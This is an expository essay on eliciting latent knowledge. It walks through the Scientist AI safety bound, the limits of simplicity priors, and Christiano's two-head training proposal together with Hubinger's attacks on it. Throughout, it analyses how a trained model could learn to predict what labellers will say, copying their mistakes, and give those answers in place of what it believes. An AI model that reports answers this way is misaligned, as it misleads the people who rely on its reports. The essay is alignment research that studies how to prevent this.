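*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that as computing power increases, the system's answers converge to the correct probabilities, meaning those that follow from the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers approximate these probabilities and don't depend on any preference about what the answers will cause. If the data contain no hint that anyone hacks cameras, an honest Predictor may therefore give a 99% probability that a cat is present when there is none.

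One of the 2026 paper's two main claims is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor should approach the ideal probabilities, and cases in which it is confident but the ideal probabilities do not justify confidence should become vanishingly rare. This follows from an assumption that training converges, which Bengio and colleagues do not prove for any particular training method.

The other claim is about safety. Training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour Predictors that steer the world towards some outcome. A separate guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to decide whether to release an answer. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove, under stated conditions, that

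$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a harm that occurs only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

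Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The faked feed shows how much independence matters. If one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 mistakes, *R* is at least one in a million. A Predictor that treats "this reply is safe" as "people would call this reply safe" has such a flaw whenever people overlook the danger. Whether this flaw is rare depends on the earlier argument about what the hidden variables come to mean. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice.

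They say they have only partly mitigated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to put its hidden statements into words, so people can inspect them, but the network might also hold beliefs that it never puts into words. The safety claim is probabilistic and depends on assumptions about which Predictors are common, so it is weaker than the guarantee that Friedl and colleagues prove training on feedback about behaviour cannot provide.

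### From aims to beliefs

The Dawid–Skene method and Scientist AI both separate the facts behind human answers from the process that turns those facts into answers. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a simplicity prior can't separate a person's aims from the planning that turns aims into actions, so it may not be able to separate the facts from the answering process either.

They represent a person's aims as a reward function *R*, which scores actions, and the person's planning as a function *p*, which includes all their biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. Many pairs of *p* and *R* still fit this behaviour, and each pair has a counterpart in question answering.

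| Pair that fits the behaviour | What it implies about aims | Counterpart for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | The person has no aims and would act this way regardless | The person recites fixed answers regardless of the facts |
| Greedy planner | The person wants to do exactly what they do | The person is never wrong |
| Anti-greedy planner | The person wants to avoid everything they do | The person is always wrong |
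| Reversed planner | The person's real aims are reversed, and so is their planning | The person's accuracy and the facts are both reversed |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners are among the simplest explanations, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is more complex. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

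They do prove that reversing both the aims and the planning adds little complexity in any reasonable programming language, since the two reversals cancel out. If the reversal adds 5 bits, a simplicity prior favours the real aims by only 32 to 1, and observing the person further cannot improve those odds. The solution in which Ann is right 10% of the time is the same kind of reversal.

The analogy is exact if human answers are the only evidence about the facts, but it fails when the facts have other effects. In Mindermann and Armstrong's model, a person's aims affect the world only through what the person does, but a cat also adds weight to a scale, eats food and leaves hair on the sofa. A theory in which there is no cat whenever people report one needs other explanations for these effects, and each one makes the theory longer. A simplicity prior can therefore help separate facts from mistakes,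 even though it can't separate aims from mistakes. People can also check for a cat by looking in the room, but they can't observe an aim directly.

However, many important questions are partly about aims. Alice can check whether someone has sent her a letter, but whether the sender means it as a threat depends on what they want and believe. Mindermann and Armstrong count false beliefs among the limitations that make human planning imperfect, so we can't determine people's beliefs from their behaviour either. If Alice walks to the station after the last train has left, she may want a train and believe there is one, or she may know there isn't and want a walk.

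Bengio and colleagues count intentions, thoughts and beliefs as things nobody observes directly, so Scientist AI can only infer their probabilities. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such inferences need "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. To tell Alice whether the letter is a threat, a system would need to get similar assumptions from a source other than observed behaviour.

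## Which target is simpler to learn, and a proposal to even the cost

Once both targets fit every recorded answer, the choice between them depends only on the prior, and a simplicity prior favours the one with the shorter description. In the earlier table, the human-answer predictor was 3 bits shorter than the honest reporter, but those lengths were invented, and researchers disagree about the real ones. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano drew on seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way of getting capable models to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano thought the predictor might be much shorter, and that year he proposed a training method that would remove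 its advantage.

### Why predicting people might take fewer bits

Both targets need the same world model. If it is good enough to predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it also contains a lot of information about people, including the ones who label the training data. The predictor therefore needs only a short extra instruction to find the answer that will go into the training set and output it. The honest reporter needs rules that connect the system's internal states to words such as "cat", "threaten" and "tonight". Written out naively, these rules contain the meaning of all of natural language, and Christiano expected much of that information to be impossible to compress.

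He illustrated the gap with round numbers. The world model takes *N* bits, where *N* is a trillion. The part that produces honest answers takes 10,000 bits, and the part that predicts human answers takes 1,000. The honest reporter therefore takes *N* + 10,000 bits in total and the predictor *N* + 1,000. Because both include the same world model, the difference is only 9,000 bits, but under a simplicity prior that still makes the predictor 2^9,000 times as likely, or about 10^2,709 times.

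The predictor needs only 1,000 bits because the world model already includes people. A system that forecasts tides has no model of labellers, so a predictor would have to add one, which would take far more than 1,000 bits. Christiano considered keeping information about humans away from a system for this reason. He concluded that it would deal with the problem but seemed hard to do in practice. It is also hardly an option for a system that has to answer questions about Alice.

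The predictor's other advantage is that it also fits the labellers' mistakes. This advantage does not depend on the predictor's length, so a remedy for the gap in length has to come with a remedy for bad labels.

### Why the translation might be cheap too

The same fact about the world model can support the opposite conclusion. If it contains people who speak a language, it contains a great deal of information about that language, and an honest reporter might reuse it. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger compares the two programs that differ only in their third line. The honest program is at least as probable as the other under a simplicity prior if

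$$K(\text{honest line} \mid \text{world model}) \leq K(\text{predicting line} \mid \text{world model})$$

where *K* is the number of bits needed to specify a line when the world model is already available. On its own, the honest line is much longer. But if 9,800 of its 10,000 bits are already present in the model of people, and it takes 800 bits to say where they are, the honest line costs only 200 + 800 = 1,000 bits, and the two programs tie.

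Hubinger thought it very plausible that the world model would make up the whole difference in this way, but gave two cases in which it wouldn't. In the first, the world model represents people as networks of neurons. It can predict which words a labeller will type, so the predictor works as before, but it has no convenient entry linking the word "cat" to cats. In the second, the world model contains a procedure by which people turn what they know into words, along with the mistakes they make when they use it. The shortest way to reuse that procedure is to copy it with the mistakes. If the labellers call Alice safe whenever they see no stranger near her, a reporter that copies the procedure will call her safe too, even when someone has threatened her by letter.

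A network trained mostly on human writing seems unlikely to represent the writers neuron by neuron, but it could easily store their habits of speech together with their errors. The second case is therefore more worrying for current systems. Even if neither case applies, the argument only shows that the two targets are equally simple to learn, and developers would still need something to make training produce the honest one. Hubinger then assumed that a simplicity prior was not enough and examined Christiano's proposal on that basis.

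### Making agreement pay for the translation

Christiano started from the idea that the honest reporter specifies how language works twice, once in its world model, which includes how people use language, and again in its translation. The predictor avoids this duplication by specifying the people and deriving the language from them. Christiano wanted to specify the language instead and derive much of the description of the people from it.

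His scheme trains one model with two outputs, which he called heads. One is meant to give the honest answer and the other to predict the human answer. They share nearly all their computation, since most of the work lies in figuring out what is happening. Developers first collect questions on which they believe the honest answer and the human answer are the same. They then treat the model as if someone had filled it in at random in two stages:

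1. The first stage fixes both outputs and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, again and again until the two outputs agree on all the collected questions.

The learning algorithm looks for the model most likely to have produced the training data through this process.

A language with three words shows why the repeated attempts save bits. People could attach "cat", "dog" and "fox" to the three animals in six ways, so specifying their usage takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the first stage has fixed an honest output that uses the words in one particular way, the second stage keeps only the one in six world models whose people use them the same way. After conditioning, the correct usage is six times as probable as before, so it takes 2.6 fewer bits to specify.

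The saving depends on the questions. If they are all about cats, two of the six usages pass, because no question tests whether people swap "dog" and "fox", and the saving falls to 1.6 bits. The questions also have to be ones that people answer correctly. If they include the room with the hacked camera, an accurate model of the people makes the two outputs disagree, so the second stage rejects that model.

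For the full language, Christiano estimated the saving by comparing two ways of arriving at correct usage. The first is to draw an honest output at random from the simplicity prior. Specifying a correct one takes 10,000 bits, so the draw is correct with probability 2^−10,000. The second is to draw a world model at random and see how its people talk. If this is equally likely to produce correct usage, one world model in 2^10,000 passes the test, and conditioning saves 10,000 bits.

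| Model | World model | Outputs | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | *N* | 1,000 | 0 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Honest reporter alone | *N* | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 |
| Both outputs, no condition | *N* | 11,000 | 0 | *N* + 11,000 |
| Both outputs, conditioned on agreement | *N* | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |

In Christiano's version, the first stage takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes *N*/2 − 10,000. One commenter asked why the first stage needs any of the world model. The bit count doesn't require it, because putting only the outputs in the first stage gives 11,000 + (*N* − 10,000), the same total. In Hubinger's version, the first stage instead contains everything except a hole the size of a human, which the second stage fills.

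### Is the saving 10,000 bits or 9,000?

Another commenter thought the agreement should save only 9,000 bits, the difference between the two outputs, which would make the total *N* + 2,000 and leave the predictor simpler. They reasoned that if the honest output takes 9,000 more bits, people who answer truthfully must be 2^9,000 times rarer in the world model than people who don't.

Christiano replied that the length of an output is not a frequency of people in the world model, and he was right about the arithmetic. By the time the second stage begins, the predicting output already exists and its length has been counted. The only remaining uncertainty is what the people in the world model will say. In the three-word language, one world model in six has people who use the words as the honest output does. This is true whether the instruction "output what the person says" takes 1 bit or 1,000,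 so it is a mistake to subtract the length of that instruction from the bits saved.

The saving could still be smaller than 10,000 for another reason. The total is *N* + 11,000 − *s*, where one world model in 2^*s* makes the outputs agree. If random world models tend to produce people who speak correctly, more of them make the outputs agree, and *s* is lower. With *s* at 2,000, the two-headed model needs *N* + 9,000 bits, 8,000 more than the predictor. Christiano's example was a world model that runs physics from the Big Bang until language users evolve, which might well be a better source of correct usage than a random short program. He thought such cases would be fine if developers combined his scheme with iterated amplification, in which people label data with the help of earlier versions of the system, but he did not work this out.

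The saving can't rise much above 10,000 either. The second stage can always make the outputs agree by turning the predicting output into a copy of the honest one, or by building such a copy somewhere in the world model. About one in 2^10,000 random ways of filling in the second stage does this, so agreement is never much rarer than that. Christiano concluded that the scheme could at most offset the complexity the honest output had added, which would remove honesty's disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

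This also explains why the two outputs don't become identical, as a third commenter expected they would. Identical outputs agree in every possible world, so conditioning on their agreement rules out no worlds and saves no bits. Two honest outputs take 10,000 bits, assuming the second copies the first and needs no extra bits, and the total stays at *N* + 10,000.

An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle give the same saving by itself, because a short program could store the first stage and an instruction to search for a second stage that makes the outputs agree. But the program would have to repeat that search whenever someone asked a question. Christiano wanted the search to happen during training, so that the finished model would run quickly.

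*Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) first explains the algorithm without machine learning, because its author had found the algorithm confusing. It also notes that Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge contains a similar algorithm, meant to penalise a reporter (the part that turns a predictor's internal state into answers) if it would work with many different predictors.

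### The objective, term by term

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a long list of numbers, the parameters, in small steps. Nobody pays for a neural network in bits, and one commenter doubted that talk of spending them made sense for this kind of training. Christiano replaced bits with distance: the further the parameters move from their starting point θ₀, the less probable the model is under the prior. Call the parameters after the first stage θ₁ and after the second θ₂. Reconstructed from Christiano's description of its five terms, the quantity that training should maximise is

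$$L(\theta_2)-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda C(\theta_2)-\log\int e^{-\lVert\theta_2'-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda C(\theta_2')}\,d\theta_2'$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *L*(θ₂) | How well the first output fits the recorded answers, as a log probability |
| −‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² | The prior on the first stage, which falls as θ₁ moves away from the starting point |
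| −‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² | The prior on the second stage, which falls as θ₂ moves away from θ₁ |
| −λ*C*(θ₂) | A penalty for disagreement, where *C* is the average difference between the two outputs on the collected questions and λ is a large number |
| The term with the integral | The saving from conditioning on agreement |

We can combine the distances with a log probability because a squared distance, suitably scaled, is the logarithm of a bell curve. The second and third terms therefore assign higher probability to parameters near their starting values. An infinite λ would rule out any disagreement, but gradient descent needs a smooth quantity.

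The integral adds up the weight of every second stage, with very little weight for those in which the outputs disagree. If the outputs agree in only a thousandth of the second stages, weighted by the prior, the integral is about a thousandth of what it would be without the condition. Subtracting its logarithm then adds about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, to the total. This is the same as rescaling the surviving candidates after an observation. The subtraction favors a first stage that makes agreement rare. In Christiano's description, θ₁ can push the two outputs apart so that improving the world model brings them back together.

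Squaring the distances favors splitting each parameter's movement between the two stages. If a parameter has to move from 0 to 2, moving it all in the first stage gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while moving it by 1 in each stage gives 1 + 1 = 2. The prior therefore favors moving θ₁ halfway on everything, which is why Christiano's arithmetic puts half the world model in each stage. But the argument for the saving assumes that the outputs can go in the first stage and the people in the second. A penalty on plain distance would allow this, since any split of the movement from 0 to 2 gives a penalty of 2. Christiano gave the problem with squared distances as one reason he didn't particularly believe this formulation would work, though he remained interested in the general approach.

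Estimating the integral also takes a lot of computation. Each candidate θ₁ has its own integral, and each estimate requires a round of optimisation, so a naive method runs one training process inside another. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding this. The best second stage should change only slightly when θ₁ changes slightly, so developers could alternate between small steps on each. Generative adversarial networks rely on the same assumption. One network produces fake images while another learns to detect them, and neither is fully trained before the other is updated.

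Training can make the outputs agree by simplifying the modelled world instead of making its people speak correctly. In a world where nothing ever happens to Alice, both outputs can say "no" to every question about her. To remove this incentive, Christiano would treat the honest output as fixed when calculating how to reduce *C*, so that only the predicted person changes to match it. He thought this change made the algorithm look a lot more likely to work, but also harder to reason about as a whole, and he saw no equivalent for a search over programs. He was much less comfortable with this detail, describing himself as "very uneasy" about the situation, and called this first step the most confusing, ambitious and uncertain part of the proposal.

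### A more careful set of labels

The two-headed model and the plain predictor are tied at *N* + 1,000 bits each. In his second step, Christiano tries to break the tie with two labelling processes. In the simple one, someone in the house says what is going on. In the careful one, people gather camera footage, answers from many others and computer records, and do their best to find the truth, perhaps with help from AI systems. They can also label hypothetical cases from a generative model.

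The developers then build two datasets. The small one contains questions that they believe the simple process answers correctly. The large one adds questions on which the simple process makes a mistake that the careful one catches. Christiano suggested adding perhaps 10%, so if the small dataset had 100,000 questions, the large one would add 10,000. In one of these, the person in the house might have missed the blackmail while the careful labellers found the letter. The two outputs have to agree only on the small dataset, but the first output has to fit the large one.

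If developers just add correctly labelled examples of blackmail to the training data, as people often suggest, the system can learn to predict the careful labellers instead of reporting what it believes. By definition, the developers can't add examples that those labellers get wrong. Suppose a predictor of the careful process takes 2,000 bits and a predictor of the simple process takes 1,000. Without the first step, the caught mistakes would rule out the simple predictor and leave the careful one at *N* + 2,000 bits and the honest reporter at *N* + 10,000, so the careful predictor would win by 8,000 bits.

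With the first step, each output can learn any of three functions, which gives nine pairs.

| First output | Second output | Cost of outputs | Saved by agreement | Total | Fits the large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 | Yes |
| Honest | Careful | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 | Yes |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 | Yes |
| Careful | Simple | At least 2,000 | *s* | At least *N* + 2,000 − *s* | Yes |
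| Careful | Careful | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 | Yes |
| Careful | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 | Yes |
| Simple | Honest | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 | No |
| Simple | Careful | At least 2,000 | *s* | At least *N* + 2,000 − *s* | No |
| Simple | Simple | 1,000 | 0 | *N* + 1,000 | No |

Christiano gave no totals for the last three pairs, since they don't fit the data, but the same arithmetic gives them and shows how much depends on the caught mistakes. A simple first output with an honest second output has exactly the same total as the pair he wanted, so the prior doesn't separate the two, but the large dataset easily does. Under the earlier rule that one label in a hundred is wrong, each caught mistake adds a penalty of about 6.6 bits to the simple predictor, so 10,000 of them add about 66,000 bits.

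Among the pairs that fit, the honest output with the simple predictor needs at least 1,000 fewer bits than any other pair whose total is known. The careful output with the simple predictor could still beat it. If one world model in 2^*s* makes the careful and simple processes agree on the small dataset, conditioning on agreement saves this pair *s* bits too. If *s* is 500, the pair needs at least *N* + 1,500 bits and loses. If *s* is 1,500, it could need as few as *N* + 500 bits and win, and the system would then answer as the careful labellers do. Christiano expected *s* to be small because, in ordinary conditions, the careful process mostly returns the answer that the person in the house gave. He called this assumption possibly "dicey".

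He called the assumptions behind the table, taken together, "somewhat-heroic". Besides the low value of *s*, they include the following:

- The honest output and the careful process agree on every question in the large dataset, and all three functions agree on the small one.
- The small dataset is rich enough to determine the whole of correct language use, so that agreement on it recovers all 10,000 bits.
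- A predictor of the careful process takes more bits than a predictor of the simple one. For the pair with a careful first output and an honest second, this has to remain true even when the honest output is already available.

Christiano's main hope for the last of these was that the careful process would use AI assistants as large as the system in training. A system can't easily simulate something its own size, so it would have to predict the assistants indirectly, for example by working out the equilibrium of a game among copies of itself. That might take more bits than predicting one person. He worried most that predicting one person efficiently might need equally elaborate tricks, in which case the careful predictor would no longer be at a disadvantage. He acknowledged that several of his assumptions could easily fail, and that some pair outside the nine might do better than any of them.

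The bit counts also can't be used to determine what gradient descent will favor in a real network, which only experiments can show. They are most useful for showing which assumptions the proposal depends on. Hubinger's later criticisms of the proposal focused on what else a model could gain from the condition that the outputs agree.

### Learning only from clear comparisons

If the careful labellers make mistakes, a predictor of their labelling process fits those mistakes, while the honest output doesn't. Each mistake reduces the honest output's 1,000-bit lead by 6.6 bits, so about 151 mistakes would eliminate it. With one wrong label in a thousand, that would take about 151,000 questions.

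Differences in wording would use up the lead even faster. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that many different strings can correctly answer one question, and that picking the one a person would write takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. If there are ten equally good wordings and the honest output is one of them at random, it loses 3.3 bits per question to a perfect predictor of the labeller, and the lead lasts about 300 questions.

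Christiano's third step therefore replaces copied answers with the clear comparisons he also recommended for open questions. A pair of the model's answers enters the training data only if people are confident that one is better, so the model isn't penalized for giving an honest answer in unusual words. Training goes wrong only when the model gives a good honest answer and people confidently prefer a bad one. Clear comparisons also help with the previous step, which needs the simple and careful labels to match exactly wherever the two outputs must agree.

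Even then, he didn't require perfect labels, only labels without errors the model can identify. In his example, someone counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else, and the careful labellers who study the video later miss it too. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the honest output gives the same wrong number and matches the label as well as the predictor does. The label does harm only if the model knows about the chair and also understands why people overlooked it.

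A model that understands the mistake might be able to explain it. Christiano suggested asking the model why the labellers could be wrong, and withholding judgement whenever its explanation was plausible. People then don't have to find the chair themselves, only avoid confidently dismissing a true account of how they missed it. The danger is a model that invents elaborate accounts of human error. Training would neither penalise nor favour such a model as long as its stories were plausible enough. Christiano relied on the first two steps to make it less probable than the honest reporter, provided that making up stories did not save many bits.

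Developers can also refuse to collect data while capable adversaries are trying to mislead the labellers. For many alignment methods this precaution is partly circular, because the AI protects people from manipulation only as long as it predicts that nobody will manipulate them. This system needs clean data only from the past. If nobody corrupted the labels before Tuesday, it can warn people about an intruder who starts deceiving them that day.

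Christiano described other ideas for reducing errors, such as combining the judgements of several systems, as hopes more than algorithms. Developers might still need ordinary imitation of text in early training to keep the system competitive, and would then have to adapt the whole scheme to it. He was relatively optimistic about label errors because they resemble problems that machine learning has dealt with before. He later wrote that he didn't think the proposal had succeeded. He was reasonably optimistic that some approach could handle both the predictor's shorter description and its better fit to mistakes, but he now said that clear comparisons still had many problems and might not be fixable.

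Removing careless mistakes from the labels may also favour a different imitator. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano wrote that techniques like these might teach a system something close to the idealised HumanAnswer instead of the flawed answer a real person gives. The table of nine pairs doesn't include such a system, and Christiano's figures don't include an estimate of its length.

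## How the two-head proposal fails

Christiano warned that some model outside his nine pairs might need fewer bits than the pair he wanted. Hubinger, who had worked on the proposal with him, looked for such models in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* and found several. He set up the search as a contest. A defender proposes a prior that developers could plausibly implement and writes an honest model that needs no more bits under that prior than one that predicts human answers. An attacker then tries to write a bad model that needs fewer bits than the honest one. Hubinger considers only the first step of the proposal, so a tie counts as a win for the defender.

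In pseudocode, his two three-line programs are:

```
def honest_reporter(x, q):
    axioms = world_model(x)
    facts  = deduce(axioms)
    return translate(q, facts)

def human_answer_predictor(x, q):
    axioms = world_model(x)
    facts  = deduce(axioms)
    return find_human_answer(q, facts)
```

Here *x* is the input, such as a video, and *q* is the question. Hubinger assumes that both models fit every training answer, so which one training selects depends only on their length. He admits that this assumption is questionable if developers stop training early.

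### What the defender has to show

In Hubinger's version of the two-head proposal, the second stage supplies only the human model *H*, which is the world model's description of people. He approximates the saving from agreement by the length of the shortest human model that makes the two outputs agree, so the defender has to show that

$$K(\text{translate}) \leq \min_{H:\ \text{the outputs agree}} K(H)$$

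where *K* is a length in bits. In Christiano's example, both sides are 10,000 and the honest model ties. The approximation can overstate the saving but never understate it, because every additional human model that passes makes agreement less rare. Christiano conjectured that the approximation is only ever off by a constant factor, but Hubinger had neither a proof nor an estimate of the factor.

The attacks are easier to follow if a yes-or-no check replaces the second output. The first stage specifies the check, and the second stage repeatedly fills in the rest of the model until the check outputs "yes" on all the training questions. This is equivalent to the original scheme because the second output can copy the first whenever the check would output "yes" and give a different answer otherwise.

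The check can therefore impose any condition. A model's complexity includes the bits that state the condition, but not whatever follows from it. Christiano wanted models to use this saving to make the honest answer match the human one, but a human-answer predictor can use it for something else.

### Who decides what goes in each stage

The defender's arithmetic assumes that dividing the model's parts between the two stages takes no extra bits. If the prior favours a different division from the one the honest model needs, the honest model takes extra bits to specify and no longer ties. Hubinger calls this the bit-splitting problem. Christiano had run into it with squared distances, which favour moving every parameter halfway in each stage.

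A commenter's calculation shows how much the division matters. Suppose the first stage fixes the world model and the second fills in the two outputs, which have to agree on every input. The second stage then has to draw the same function twice, so the probability of each function is squared. If an honest output takes 10,000 bits and a predicting one takes 1,000, drawing each twice takes 20,000 and 2,000 bits, and the predictor's advantage grows from 9,000 bits to 18,000. Hubinger agreed that this division would have that effect, but said that it is only one of many and that the others behave differently.

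Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but he wasn't sure that real networks had the problem, since nobody knows whether their built-in preference for simplicity favours even splits. If it does, developers could use a network that grows during training and pays a penalty proportional to its size. Neither stage would then gain from taking half of everything. This change didn't seem too difficult to him.

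### Composition with a consistency check

A predictor can use the check to determine part of its world model without specifying that part directly. Its first stage leaves the whole world model to the second stage and requires only that the model's deductions don't contradict each other. For example, a world model fails the check if it implies both that Alice took the train and that she stayed at home. Most randomly filled-in world models presumably contain contradictions, so this short condition could save a lot of bits.

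The defender can use the same trick by requiring both consistency and agreement. This works only if agreement saves enough bits beyond those the consistency check already saves. The two conditions may overlap. For example, if the world model contains statements about how people use words, a world in which people use those words wrongly might be inconsistent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the consistency check saves 100,000 bits, including 6,000 of the 10,000 bits needed to specify correct language use. These figures exclude the few bits needed to state the check.

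| Model | Before savings | Saved by consistency | Further saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with a consistency check | *N* + 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | *N* − 99,000 |
| Honest model with agreement only | *N* + 11,000 | 0 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Honest model with both | *N* + 11,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | *N* − 93,000 |

The honest model loses by 100,000 bits without the consistency check. It still loses by 6,000 bits with both conditions, because agreement can save the same bits only once.

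The honest translation is at a disadvantage because it belongs to the first stage, so its full length counts before any condition applies, while the rest of the world model benefits from the consistency check. Hubinger suggests allowing several rounds of conditioning, with the consistency check first, then the translation, then the agreement check. If consistency also shortened the translation by 6,000 bits, the honest model would total *N* − 99,000 and tie again. He had not worked this out fully and was not sure it would solve the problem. Even if it did, the extra rounds could be extremely hard to implement.

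### Getting the data for free

A stronger attack uses the training inputs. Suppose the second half of each training video can be predicted from the first. A predictor can leave its world model to be determined in the second stage and use a check that requires the world model to predict the second half of every video. Stating this condition takes few bits, but satisfying it may require nearly everything the system needs to know about the world, including how people talk.

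The honest model can include the same condition, but agreement might then save no bits. If predicting the videos already determines all 10,000 language bits, the honest model needs 10,000 more bits than the predictor.

Hubinger calls this the dataset conditioning problem. The prior runs its check on the training inputs, so information about the data leaks into the prior. He considered this essentially fatal to Christiano's original proposal, but his repair for it was also more promising than his repairs for the other attacks.

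### Checking every possible input

The fix is to run the check on all possible inputs, not just those in the training set. The training answers still determine which model is selected, but they no longer affect the prior. Developers can't test every input, so they would train a second network to search for inputs on which the check fails.

This change creates a new difficulty because it requires agreement on all inputs, including questions that people get wrong. Christiano's version requires agreement only on questions that people answer correctly, which the developers collect in advance. The commenter who calculated the effect of the split gave the example of someone who knows no German and is asked what a German phrase means. If the honest output had to agree with that person everywhere, it would have to be "I don't know."

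Hubinger therefore adds a guard, which requires the outputs to agree only if the person should understand the question. If the guard instead tested whether the person does understand, the obvious way to define understanding would be that the person's answer matches the honest one. The condition would then be that the two answers agree whenever they agree, which is always true and saves no bits. A proper guard takes extra bits to specify, and Hubinger had no satisfactory way to write a short one. But he thought this was the unsolved problem most likely to turn out not to matter, because a simple guard intuitively ought to exist.

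The attacker can also try to bring the training data back in. For example, a check could require the model to predict the second half of an input only if the input is realistic. But a model has to know what happens in the world to tell which videos are realistic. Hubinger thinks a test for realism might take about as many bits as the whole world model, which would leave the attacker with little or no gain.

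A simpler test uses cryptographic signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't forge it. If the training data contain a public key and some documents signed with it, the attacker can require the model to predict the second half of any document with a valid signature. A short program can verify these signatures and so pick out real human writing.

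This attack works only if the network that searches for failures has access to the training data. That network can then supply the signed documents, and the check again gives the predictor a model of human writing that it doesn't have to specify itself. Without the data, the network can't produce a single validly signed document, so the condition has no effect. Developers could stop the attack by never showing the network any training data, but Hubinger worried that this restriction might make the prior essentially impossible to implement in machine learning.

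### People who never let it happen

Another attack keeps the honest output but bases it on a false model of the world. The human model is changed so that people always act to prevent some event that never occurs in the training data. The model then doesn't need to describe what people would do if the event occurred.

Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. The training data doesn't show how such a person would behave, and describing that behaviour could take many bits. Saying that people always choose to die sooner may take very few. If the behaviour takes 3,000 bits to describe and the false claim takes 50 (again, invented figures), the false model is 2,950 bits shorter.

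This matters for more ordinary events too. If no training video shows blackmail, a model could save bits by assuming that nobody ever blackmails anyone. Its honest output would then be that nobody is threatening Alice. This would match the model's beliefs, but training would have favoured false beliefs.

The attack probably also works against the original proposal, but it is more serious when the outputs have to agree on every input. The real human model then has to pass the check in every strange situation, while the false one removes some of those situations.

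Christiano's partial answer was to hold the honest output fixed while training made the predicted person match it. He knew of no equivalent for a search over programs, but Hubinger found one. Hubinger's procedure draws the human model twice. The honest output uses the first version and the predicted person comes from the second, so changing the second version can no longer simplify the world that the honest output describes.

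Hubinger calculated that this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage against event avoidance, which may not be enough in severe cases. He suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor as large as necessary, but had not done the analysis. One of the draws also has to be uniform over all possible human models, which is probably impossible in a neural network. He hoped that ordinary training with the honest output held fixed would have the same effect, but had no strong argument that it would.

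### Rocks for brains

The guard allows the simplest attack. It uses the human model to determine whether someone should understand a question. If people in that model understand nothing, the guard exempts every question, so the outputs never have to agree and the check always passes.

People who understand nothing can't answer the training questions, so the trained model won't contain them, but they still limit how many bits the check saves. The saving depends on how rarely a second stage passes the check, counting even those that the training data later rule out. If one random world model in 2^20 contains such people, at least that fraction passes, and the check saves at most 20 bits. The honest model then needs at least *N* + 11,000 − 20 = *N* + 10,980 bits, even without the bits for the guard, compared with *N* + 1,000 for the predictor.

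This result doesn't depend on the rough estimate of the saving. The saving can never exceed the length of the shortest human model that passes, and a model of a person who understands nothing is very short.

Another version does fit the data. The honest output needs the human model to answer questions about people, such as whether Alice will take the train, but a model could keep enough detail for those questions and leave out everything people believe about the rest of the world.

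Hubinger considered the "rocks for brains" problem essentially fatal to the repaired proposal, just as dataset conditioning was to the original. Developers face one problem or the other, depending on where they check for agreement. If they check only the training questions, the predictor gets its world model without a penalty. If they check all inputs, they need a guard, which people who understand nothing can get past.

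Hubinger did see a possible way out, which is a guard that makes no reference to the human model. It could require agreement only on basic facts about the world, such as whether there is a cat in the room. The difficulty is to define "basic" briefly without mentioning what people know. When Hubinger introduces the attack, he expects that an independent guard would have to be quite large, which would defeat its purpose. But in his suggestions for future work, he writes that finding a suitable notion of basic facts doesn't seem that difficult. Since he gives no definition, the pessimistic view seems safer.

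The contest shows that particular versions of the prior fail under particular assumptions about length. Nobody has measured these lengths in a trained network. But the attacks all work for the same reason, because the developers give a discount for satisfying a condition and can't control which condition the model uses. If a repair blocks one condition, the attacker can therefore look for another.

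### When the world models don't match

Christiano found a separate failure when he tried to apply the scheme to his example of the person and the system with different world models. In that example, an honest reporter has to include the translation map *c*, which a system that computes HumanAnswer doesn't need.

This argument, unlike the earlier one for the predictor, doesn't depend on the system having a model of people anyway. Imitating a person's reasoning could be simpler than honesty even for a system that had no other reason to predict people.

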